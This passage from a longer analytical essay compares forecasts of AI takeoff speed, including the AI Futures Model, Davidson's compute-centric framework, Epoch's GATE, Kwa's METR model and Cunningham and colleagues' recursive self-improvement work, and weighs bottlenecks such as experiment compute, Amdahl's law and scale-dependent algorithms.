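Three other changes added about a year each. The group revised its estimates of how AI's time horizon would grow, expected slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff, and counted experiment compute as an input to software progress, where it had previously counted only labour.

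### Time horizons that reach infinity

In December 2025 the first stage still relied on METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that an AC would need.

A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so if AI is ever to beat people at coding tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, which forecasters call *superexponential* growth. Lifland reasons that long tasks have much in common. An AI has to learn many separate skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks, it mostly needs to get a little better at planning and noticing its own mistakes, which it can already do well.

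The model represents this by making each doubling of the horizon take a fixed fraction of the effective compute that the previous one took, measured in orders of magnitude. If the next doubling takes half an order of magnitude and the fraction is 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 5 orders of magnitude. If the fraction is 0.99, it becomes infinite after 50. Both curves are superexponential, and they would be hard to tell apart for the next few doublings.

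Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability for AI 2027 and about 90% in the newer model. He chose the fraction mostly by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be, and partly by checking the fit to past data. METR objected that this choice alone could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, pointed out another difficulty: METR times only the people who succeed. A task that one person in 10,000 can do counts as a one-hour task if that person takes an hour. An AI that succeeded at such tasks 30% of the time would have a 50% horizon of less than an hour, even though it was better at them than almost everyone. The horizon of an AI that surpassed people could therefore stay finite, depending on which tasks METR chose.

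The evidence up to then was inconclusive. Horizons had grown faster since 2024, which could have been the start of the upward bend. Kokotajlo was inclined to doubt this because scores on other benchmarks had also begun rising faster, including some that nobody expects to go to infinity. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. He also thought they couldn't keep expanding it at that pace. Lifland expected AI's success rate to fall less steeply with task length as AI got better at long tasks, but he said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

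### The August 2026 revision

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to set the effective compute needed for an AC, and gave most weight to coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to a company's software engineers. A simplified version of the calculation needs three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. He subtracted 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help. Uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC would arrive in about May 2028.

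The advantage of using uplift is that a wrong guess about the threshold for an AC shifts the forecast less. If an AC needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it arrives less than four months later. By contrast, the two time horizons Kokotajlo had considered for an AC, one month and 100 years, are more than ten doublings apart, which would take over three years at four months per doubling.

The doubling time is harder to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic staff put coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower. The survey-based doubling time would be too short if employees exaggerated the benefit more as they grew more enthusiastic,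 but a constant degree of exaggeration would not affect it. A doubling time of ten months would move the AC to early 2030.

The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The group extends this relationship to the revenue it would expect a company with an AC to have. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on how many chips a company uses to serve customers and how much it charges them.

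With Kokotajlo's estimates, the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three people had worked separately, because he chose the inputs to all three methods while already holding a view about the answer. The group acknowledged that this could have unconsciously influenced its choices.

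The December model let every software improvement help immediately, but a real company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method. The August version simulates these training runs, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised two estimates, which has the opposite effect. His estimate of the gap in taste between researchers went from 3.7 to 4 times, and his estimate of how quickly AI crosses that gap rose by about a tenth. He made both changes because of unpublished tests of research taste by a group called P-Zero Research.

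Together these two increases raise m by about 16%, which lowers b from 1.2 to roughly 1.07 if β stays the same, still just short of a taste-only explosion. Kokotajlo, like Lifland one of the model's main authors, used a similar gap but expected AI to cross it about 30% faster, and the same rough calculation with his figures gives a b of about 0.9. Before counting chips, coding gains or training time, research therefore slows slightly with each doubling under Lifland's figures and speeds up under Kokotajlo's.

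## How do other takeoff models treat the same period?

Every takeoff forecast depends on how much additional progress each improvement in AI makes possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor.

In a reactor, atoms release neutrons when they split, and those neutrons split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*, and when *k* is above 1 the reaction grows by itself. In Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for his team to shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction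 would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

AI's growth depends on the return from each round of reinvestment and on how long the round takes. Rounds are far shorter for software than for chips. Yudkowsky used "prompt" only for an AI that improves itself quickly, by rewriting its software or getting hold of existing computers.

Yudkowsky described three cases. If gains in intelligence take exponentially more computing power, k is below 1 and progress fizzles out. Companies might build an AI as good as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it wasn't worth the cost. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, a view he attributed roughly to Robin Hanson. If the prompt k is far above 1, a single system improves explosively.

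Yudkowsky supported the explosive case by arguing that human ancestors did not need exponentially more evolution for each gain in intelligence, and that humans have never been able to use their discoveries to build better brains. Evolution is weak evidence here, because natural selection doesn't search for ideas as researchers do. Yudkowsky didn't estimate k, but later modellers have tried to. Their estimates differ partly because some include chips and investment while others consider only software.

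### Chips, money and the share of tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff by the share of the world's cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020, rather than by named milestones. Takeoff is the period in which this share rises from 20% to 100%. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, there were enough chips to run the AIs, and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The measure therefore covers what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

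At the 20% threshold, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson got this figure from a world economy of about $100 trillion, half of which pays for labour. He thought a 5% threshold would be too low, since a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it. He thought 50% would be too high, since AI might already have transformed the economy by then.

He divided the distance by the speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do a fifth of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. The speed is how quickly effective compute grows in the largest training run, and it has three parts:

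effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

With human investment alone, Davidson's simplest calculation has effective compute growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raises this to twelve. When Davidson lets AI automate part of the work on software, chips and the rest of the economy, takeoff falls to five years, because each gain in effective compute lets AI do more of that work, which speeds up the next gain.

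When he ran the simulation many times with different inputs, the median fell to about three years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. The median fell partly because the distance can't be large if AI able to do everything needs little computing power. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI is already speeding up research when takeoff begins.

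Davidson's own median was also three years, but he widened the range at both ends to allow for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in deployment. He gave a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

As in the AI Futures Model, takeoff tends to be faster if powerful AI arrives early, but partly for a different reason. If powerful AI is easy to build, the largest training run will still be using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts. Its developer can then get through much of the takeoff by buying a larger share, without waiting for factories to make more chips.

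Davidson assumed how quickly spending would grow, whereas *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, calculates spending. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

In GATE, investment raises effective compute, which lets AI do more kinds of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each. This raises economic output, and the planner reinvests part of the gain in AI, although rapid expansion costs extra and energy or land can become scarce. AI could therefore accelerate mainly because it makes society rich enough to buy more chips, even if software research brought only modest returns.

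By default, GATE's planner knows in advance how well automation will work, though users can turn on a setting for uncertainty. Real investors don't know this, and Epoch AI expects the uncertainty to make them invest less, so the default may have chips arriving too early. GATE also omits data shortages and represents all software progress as a change in one number. It projects output, investment and automation over time under the user's assumptions, so it has no single takeoff length and no milestone for superintelligence.

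### Software alone

New chips and economic growth matter less if software can improve quickly enough without them. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a Forethought piece later that year, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated how large a software intelligence explosion would be.

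Davidson and Houlden start from fully automated AI research and hold hardware fixed. Their result depends on how much automation initially speeds up software progress, the returns to research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They give a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. These years are measured at the recent pace of overall progress, which came from both better software and more computing power, so software improvements alone would have to match the two combined.

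If r is 1.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 89% as long as the one before. Suppose efficiency doubles every eight months today and full automation initially makes progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes a month, and ten doublings take a little over six months. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last, and ten would take about two years. Even so, the first year would bring nearly seven doublings, which would take about four and a half years at the old pace. So even without an explosion, the initial speed-up can compress several years of software progress into one.

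The limits of software are the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden got their estimates largely from interviews about possible efficiency gains, and Davidson has called the results especially speculative. He also accepted that a wider range would be fair and would give more weight to very large intelligence explosions.

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model for METR contains no software explosion, although its results are dramatic. Its main equation is:

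growth in S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When f is 99%, research labour is 100 times as productive. But research speed scales with labour productivity to the power α, which is only about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so research becomes about 2.6 times as fast. Most of the growth in research output comes from the chips that Kwa assumes companies will keep adding.

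The automated share of AI research tasks, f, rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. With Kwa's values, going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousand and about 240 million times as much effective compute. Davidson gives a similar range for going from 20% to 100%, but for the whole economy rather than only AI research. Kwa starts with 25% to 50% of research tasks automated in January 2026, so his median path to 99% takes about six and a half years.

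Kwa's conclusion that AI will do nearly all research by the mid-2030s depends only weakly on most of the parameters. The date moves past 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish strongly. But he assumes that computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, and does not simulate whether anyone will pay for it. He also could not test the model on past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

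### Whether the present loop sustains itself

Davidson and Houlden begin after AI has automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the partial automation that companies already have. It considers whether AI progress could reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. AI could produce this without fully automating research, if it helped people enough. Even with full automation, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

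In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

- the return to research, or the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
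- the number of ECI points a company gains from more efficient algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. They put the third quantity at 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The product therefore reaches 1 if each additional point makes research about 15% more productive.

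If each one-point gain in a model's score makes research 15% more productive, a seven-point gain roughly triples research effort. With a return to research of 1, that is just enough for the next tripling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. With a smaller gain per point, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this test Anthropic would have had self-sustaining acceleration if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

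The best available figure is a speedup for engineers of about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold uplift. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives the 9% figure and a loop strength of about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was 1.6 times, as Greenblatt estimated, each point added only 3%. Both figures also describe the speedup in people's own work, which is usually larger than the speedup in research as a whole.

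An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI gave no help for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last eight would have been worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast doesn't settle the question either, because the test holds people and chips fixed while companies have been adding both.

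The estimate of the return to research is also out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold a year. In a note that month, two of the paper's authors at METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why an acceleration might stop soon after it starts, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only half, and progress would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process.

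An acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of work. AI could become much better at tasks whose results computers can check, including finding better algorithms, without improving as quickly at other work the economy needs. Algorithms would then improve ever faster while most professions changed at an ordinary pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, assumed that most research skill would carry over to other fields.

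### Comparing the models

| Model | Start and end | Does hardware grow? | Diminishing returns | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | SC to ASI | No | Later steps need many more years of human research | About one year |
| AI Futures Model | AC to ASI | Yes | Each software gain needs a larger stock of research | About two years, by Lifland's adjusted estimate |
| Davidson | AI able to automate 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Yes | Software and chip research both get harder | About three years |
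| *GATE* | No fixed start or end | Yes, through investment | Research gets harder, and rapid expansion costs extra | Depends on the user's settings |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research to the limits of software | No | r of about 1.2, then limits | 60% chance of over three years' progress in under a year |
| METR | 25–50% to 99% of AI research tasks | Yes, at an assumed rate | Software gets harder to improve as it becomes more efficient | About six and a half years |
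| Cunningham and colleagues | None, since they test for acceleration | No, in the calibration | Return to research of about 1 | None given |

Much of the spread in the last column comes from different definitions of takeoff. Davidson's three years end when AI can do all cognitive work about as well as human professionals, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after that. The nearest equivalent to that last stage in AI 2027's forecast is the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, which is about half a year. The two forecasts are therefore much closer on the last stage than in their headline figures. Davidson's takeoff is longer mainly because it includes years in which AI can do a fifth or half of the world's cognitive work.

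Similarly, the loop strength of about 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures doesn't contradict Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2, because the first applies to companies that still depend on people and the second to companies that no longer do. METR also points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous growth, so two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether it has begun.

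Other differences would remain even if everyone used the same start and end points. Kwa assumes that AI never automates the last research tasks, while the AI Futures Project expects it to replace human researchers completely and then choose experiments better than any human could. Future events could show one of them to be wrong. The forecasters also disagree about how quickly useful ideas run out and how much research can speed up when chips are scarce.

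How a model treats hardware growth is partly a modelling choice and partly a factual question. Davidson and Houlden hold hardware fixed to isolate the effect of software, not because they expect companies to stop buying chips. But how much hardware companies will add matters more the longer takeoff lasts.

Named milestones can distinguish between AIs that can do the same share of tasks but have different strengths. For example, an AI that writes all the code but chooses experiments badly could have the same score on Davidson's scale as one that chooses experiments well but codes badly. The first would need human scientists and the second human programmers, and they would speed up research by different amounts and leave different people in charge. Davidson acknowledges that his framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, or aware of its own situation.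 A government deciding when to intervene may care more about those abilities than about the percentage of work AI can do.

Continuous models are better at describing what happens before and between milestones. AI 2027's takeoff forecast begins with a superhuman coder, but in Davidson's simulation, AI has already been speeding up research for a while by the time it can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work. A milestone can also make a small change look like a sudden break. AI passes a milestone when it goes from doing 98% of a job to all of it, but the effect may be small if people did the remaining 2% quickly, or enormous if they were delaying everything else. Anyone building a continuous model has to state which they expect. In Kwa's model, for instance, the tasks still left to humans limit research labour at every stage.

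### Cheaper AI or more capable AI?

Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 differs from Kokotajlo and Lifland's 4 partly because the two pairs disagree about what counts as software progress.

The usual method measures how much less computing power it now takes to reach an old result. For example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. This measure is easy to interpret, and it fits Davidson's assumption that 2020 methods could have produced AI able to do all cognitive work with enough computing power. On that assumption, a new method that lets AI do something new is equivalent to more computing power.

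Kokotajlo and Lifland argue for a higher r because they think this assumption is false. If they are right, measuring how cheaply a company can now reproduce GPT-2 leaves out the most important progress.

The difference is large because a company can use the same software gain in two ways. If its software becomes three times as efficient, it can run three times as many copies of its old model or train a better one. Cunningham and colleagues cite older studies implying that one ECI point is worth as much as 16% to 35% more copies. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points, so the better model would be worth roughly three to eight times as many copies. At the low end, the two uses are equally valuable, but at the high end, counting only the extra copies leaves out most of the gain. The range is doubtful because it combines two studies that used different tasks and models.

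The choice of measure could also reverse the conclusion about self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but it covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. They also cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for all stages of training, including later ones that teach models to reason and use tools. If the true figure is 10 and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls from 15% a point to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but the 3% based on Greenblatt's figure would still be well below it.

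Counting everything has its own problem, because some apparent software progress doesn't come from research. Companies have spent heavily on better training data, and gains from buying more examples reveal little about the return to new ideas. Some new methods also work well only in very large training runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips might not be able to keep finding such gains.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are right that r should include new capabilities when forecasting takeoff, since an AI researcher's value depends on what it can do as well as on how many copies a company can run. But that doesn't support a value as high as 4, which depends on their guess about how long people would need without AI. A better estimate would require developers to publish how much of each new model's improvement came from computing power, from data and from new methods.

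## Could bottlenecks stretch takeoff over years or decades?

A one-year takeoff requires research to keep getting faster as AI improves, and that might not happen even after AI can write all the code. Experiments may need too much time or too many chips. New algorithms may work only in ever larger training runs, and an AI may need experience of the world outside the data centre before it can outdo people at everything. Each obstacle would lengthen some steps much more than others.

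### Work that AI can't hurry

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has limited value if the rest takes as long as before. In its usual form, Amdahl's law is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part gets. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and 10 of them go on an experiment that AI can't speed up. If AI does the other 90 days' work 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so a task that takes a tenth of research time and can't be sped up limits the uplift to 10.

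The table applies such limits to the formula Kokotajlo and Lifland used for AI 2027 and keeps their human-only times. The totals are slightly too low because, under Amdahl's law, the uplift would level off gradually as it approached the limit.

| Research time AI can't speed up | Highest uplift | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 (the forecast's own figure) | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.85 years |
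| 1% | 100 | 0.40 years | 0.32 years | 0.95 years | 1.7 years |
| 5% | 20 | 0.40 years | 0.95 years | 4.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 10% | 10 | 0.48 years | 1.9 years | 9.5 years | 12 years |

A 10% bottleneck adds only a month to the step from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because the forecast uplift there is low, at 5 to 25. But it lengthens the final step, to superintelligence, from two months to nine and a half years.

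Amdahl's law also casts doubt on the uplift of 5 for an SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. If nothing else changed, research would become five times as fast only if coding had taken up 81% of research time. *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on the assumptions behind AI 2027, points out that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Progress also depends on chips and data, so automating 80% of an engineer's work would make research much less than five times as fast.

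The best reply is that Amdahl's law assumes the same work still has to get done. If an AI chose its experiments so well that one taught it as much as ten do now, the 100-day project would need one day of waiting instead of ten, and the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 100 times. *When Decades Become Days* gives an example of how such gains might multiply. Research would go 2,500 times as fast if an AI learned 10 times as much by choosing better experiments, learned 5 times as much from each result, avoided the bugs that ruin half of all experiments, and ran each experiment on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. The essay offers these figures as an illustration and says that any one of the gains would be remarkable.

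Part of the bottleneck may be work that only people can do. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more efficient AI gives a developer more research labour from each chip, while more capable AI also reduces the share of tasks that still need a human. Those remaining tasks limit how much AI can speed up research overall (Amdahl's law). Extra copies of the same AI can't remove that limit, but more capable AI can keep raising it. Whether it would do so fast enough to prevent a slower takeoff is unknown. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that there is no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow research down.

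Training runs are harder to avoid. According to Chan and colleagues, they can take three months or more. If each of the three steps from SC to superintelligence needed two such runs in sequence, takeoff would last at least 18 months, however well the AI chose its experiments. A developer could shorten this by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by finding ways to train with less computing power, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

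### Too few chips for the experiments

Once AI can do research, labour will be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. These AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

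How much that matters depends on whether labour and experiment compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, as when careful thought makes an experiment unnecessary, whereas complements are of little use without each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important and a company gets 1,000 times as much labour but no more chips. Its research effort rises more than 300-fold if σ is 2.6 but less than doubles if σ is 0.5.

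Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

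But AI models were growing at the same time, so an experiment close to the size of the best model needed more and more chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many of these near-frontier experiments a company could run instead of its total computing power. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. With σ below 1, software could improve explosively on fixed hardware only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers alone would then be enough to set off an explosion.

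The two estimates differ sharply, and neither is reliable. They come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could change the result.

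The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. One of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks calculates it differently and puts σ at 0.89, although they describe the checks as giving similar results. That is just on the complements side of 1, and close enough that the true value could be on either side. The AI Futures Model's median assumption is equivalent to a σ of 0.87, and in that model unlimited coding labour makes research about 15 times as fast. If that were the limit for all AI research labour, and AI never chose experiments better than people do, AI 2027's takeoff would last about eight years, more than seven of them after SAR.

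Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI could learn more from small experiments. A researcher who can predict the behaviour of a full-sized model from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand experiments in place of one. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed thousandfold advantage wouldn't remove the bottleneck. AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't be enough, because they increase what a company can do in its experiments and its largest training run by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers already make useful predictions from very small models, but some methods that work at small scale may fail at large scale.

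Current AI agents don't seem able to replace human insight with sheer effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. Human contributors needed about $2,500 per 1% improvement, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence even about today's systems.

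A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper test, in which companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

Takeoff forecasts that hold hardware fixed assume that a company can keep finding better algorithms without larger training runs. The past may be a poor guide to whether this is possible, because companies were constantly enlarging their training runs. A well-known estimate is that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the sources of this gain.

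Researchers took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and removed later improvements one at a time. Most of these improvements had each cut the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the improvements they tested, including the Transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the type of network commonly used before. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, but the improvements overlapped.

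Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the computing power of leading models in 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and that gain also grows with scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement they could reconstruct. In very small training runs, total progress over the same years might have been only 20-fold.

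The factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of published models, looked for improvements that grow with scale and found almost none. Gundlach and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point because they compared the networks directly, but their experiments don't cover better training data or the methods companies have used since 2023 to teach models to reason.

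If they are right, fixed hardware would slow software progress at every step. The slowdown would matter most after SAR, when the most research remains in AI 2027's forecast. They give no figure for takeoff, but their numbers allow a rough calculation. On a logarithmic scale, 20-fold progress is 37% of 3,360-fold progress. If fixed hardware slowed research to 37% of its usual speed, each step would take 2.7 times as long, and AI 2027's ten months would become a little over two years. This overstates the delay if Kokotajlo and Lifland already allowed for slower progress when they guessed how long people would need on fixed hardware.

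Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but they suggest this may be because companies were looking for algorithms that work at large scale. A company that expected ten times as many chips next year had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of the chips it already had. If its chip supply stopped growing, it could direct its researchers, human or AI, towards such methods, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. This is a good reply to the claim that progress must stop without more chips, but no leading company has tried making this switch, so nobody knows how much slower the search for better algorithms would be.

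### Does automating research require automating everything?

In the Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett question the order of events in scenarios like AI 2027. They argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs, not by speeding up research. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, part of their evidence is that research and development accounts for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity.

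They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks, because most of a researcher's tasks take more than reasoning. Researchers have to pursue goals on their own, work with images as well as text, and keep track of a project over a long period. An AI that could do all this could do most other jobs too, so a company would not have a SAR while the rest of the economy still depended on people, unless other companies were slow to adopt the AI available to them.

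If an AI needs nearly general ability to become a SAR, the step from an automated coder (AC) to a SAR would take much longer. The step from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to superintelligence would be shorter, because the AI would already have that ability. Erdil and Barnett's argument therefore doesn't necessarily imply a longer takeoff overall, though takeoff would probably be longer if the difficult skills took decades to learn.

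The reply is that AI research is unusually easy to automate. Chan and colleagues point out that it happens almost entirely on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own work best and keep detailed records of it, and automating it would give them a large advantage over competitors. An AI could be an excellent AI researcher and still be unable to run a biology laboratory. The 20% figure doesn't help much here either, because it measures how much research has contributed to the economy, and a company could develop superintelligence through research that had contributed almost nothing to output by then.

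In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expects economic transformation in 30 to 35 years or more, while Barnett expects it in 10 to 15. Neither estimate gives the length of takeoff, and a late start can still lead to rapid change. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu reject an intelligence explosion but expect the economy eventually to double every year or two.

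### Weaker systems come first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, based his case for gradual change on how technologies usually develop. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the real thing, so someone will probably build a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI first. That version would make the economy grow almost as fast as the more powerful one would, and give its owners almost as much military power. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

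Bottlenecks would mainly lengthen the period around AC and SAR, when AI is useful but can't yet replace people completely. Christiano gave no times between milestones. His test of a four-year doubling in world output sets a minimum duration, but he wasn't certain events would meet it. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano's argument is convincing about the order of events but less relevant to their speed. AI 2027 also has weaker systems before stronger ones, but only five months pass between its superhuman coder and its superhuman AI researcher. Other companies can't reorganise around the weaker system in that time, and OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for part of it. There would also be little economic warning if AI's ability to improve algorithms accelerated before its broader skills did. Cunningham and colleagues consider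 this more likely in the near future than acceleration in everything at once.

A small improvement could also make a large difference if it carried AI past the point at which its progress sustains itself. But like Fermi's reactor, an AI system just past that point would speed up slowly at first, as Christiano would expect. A single new model would have to go far past that point for AI to jump from barely affecting its own progress to making it explosive.

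### Slow adoption and limits to skill

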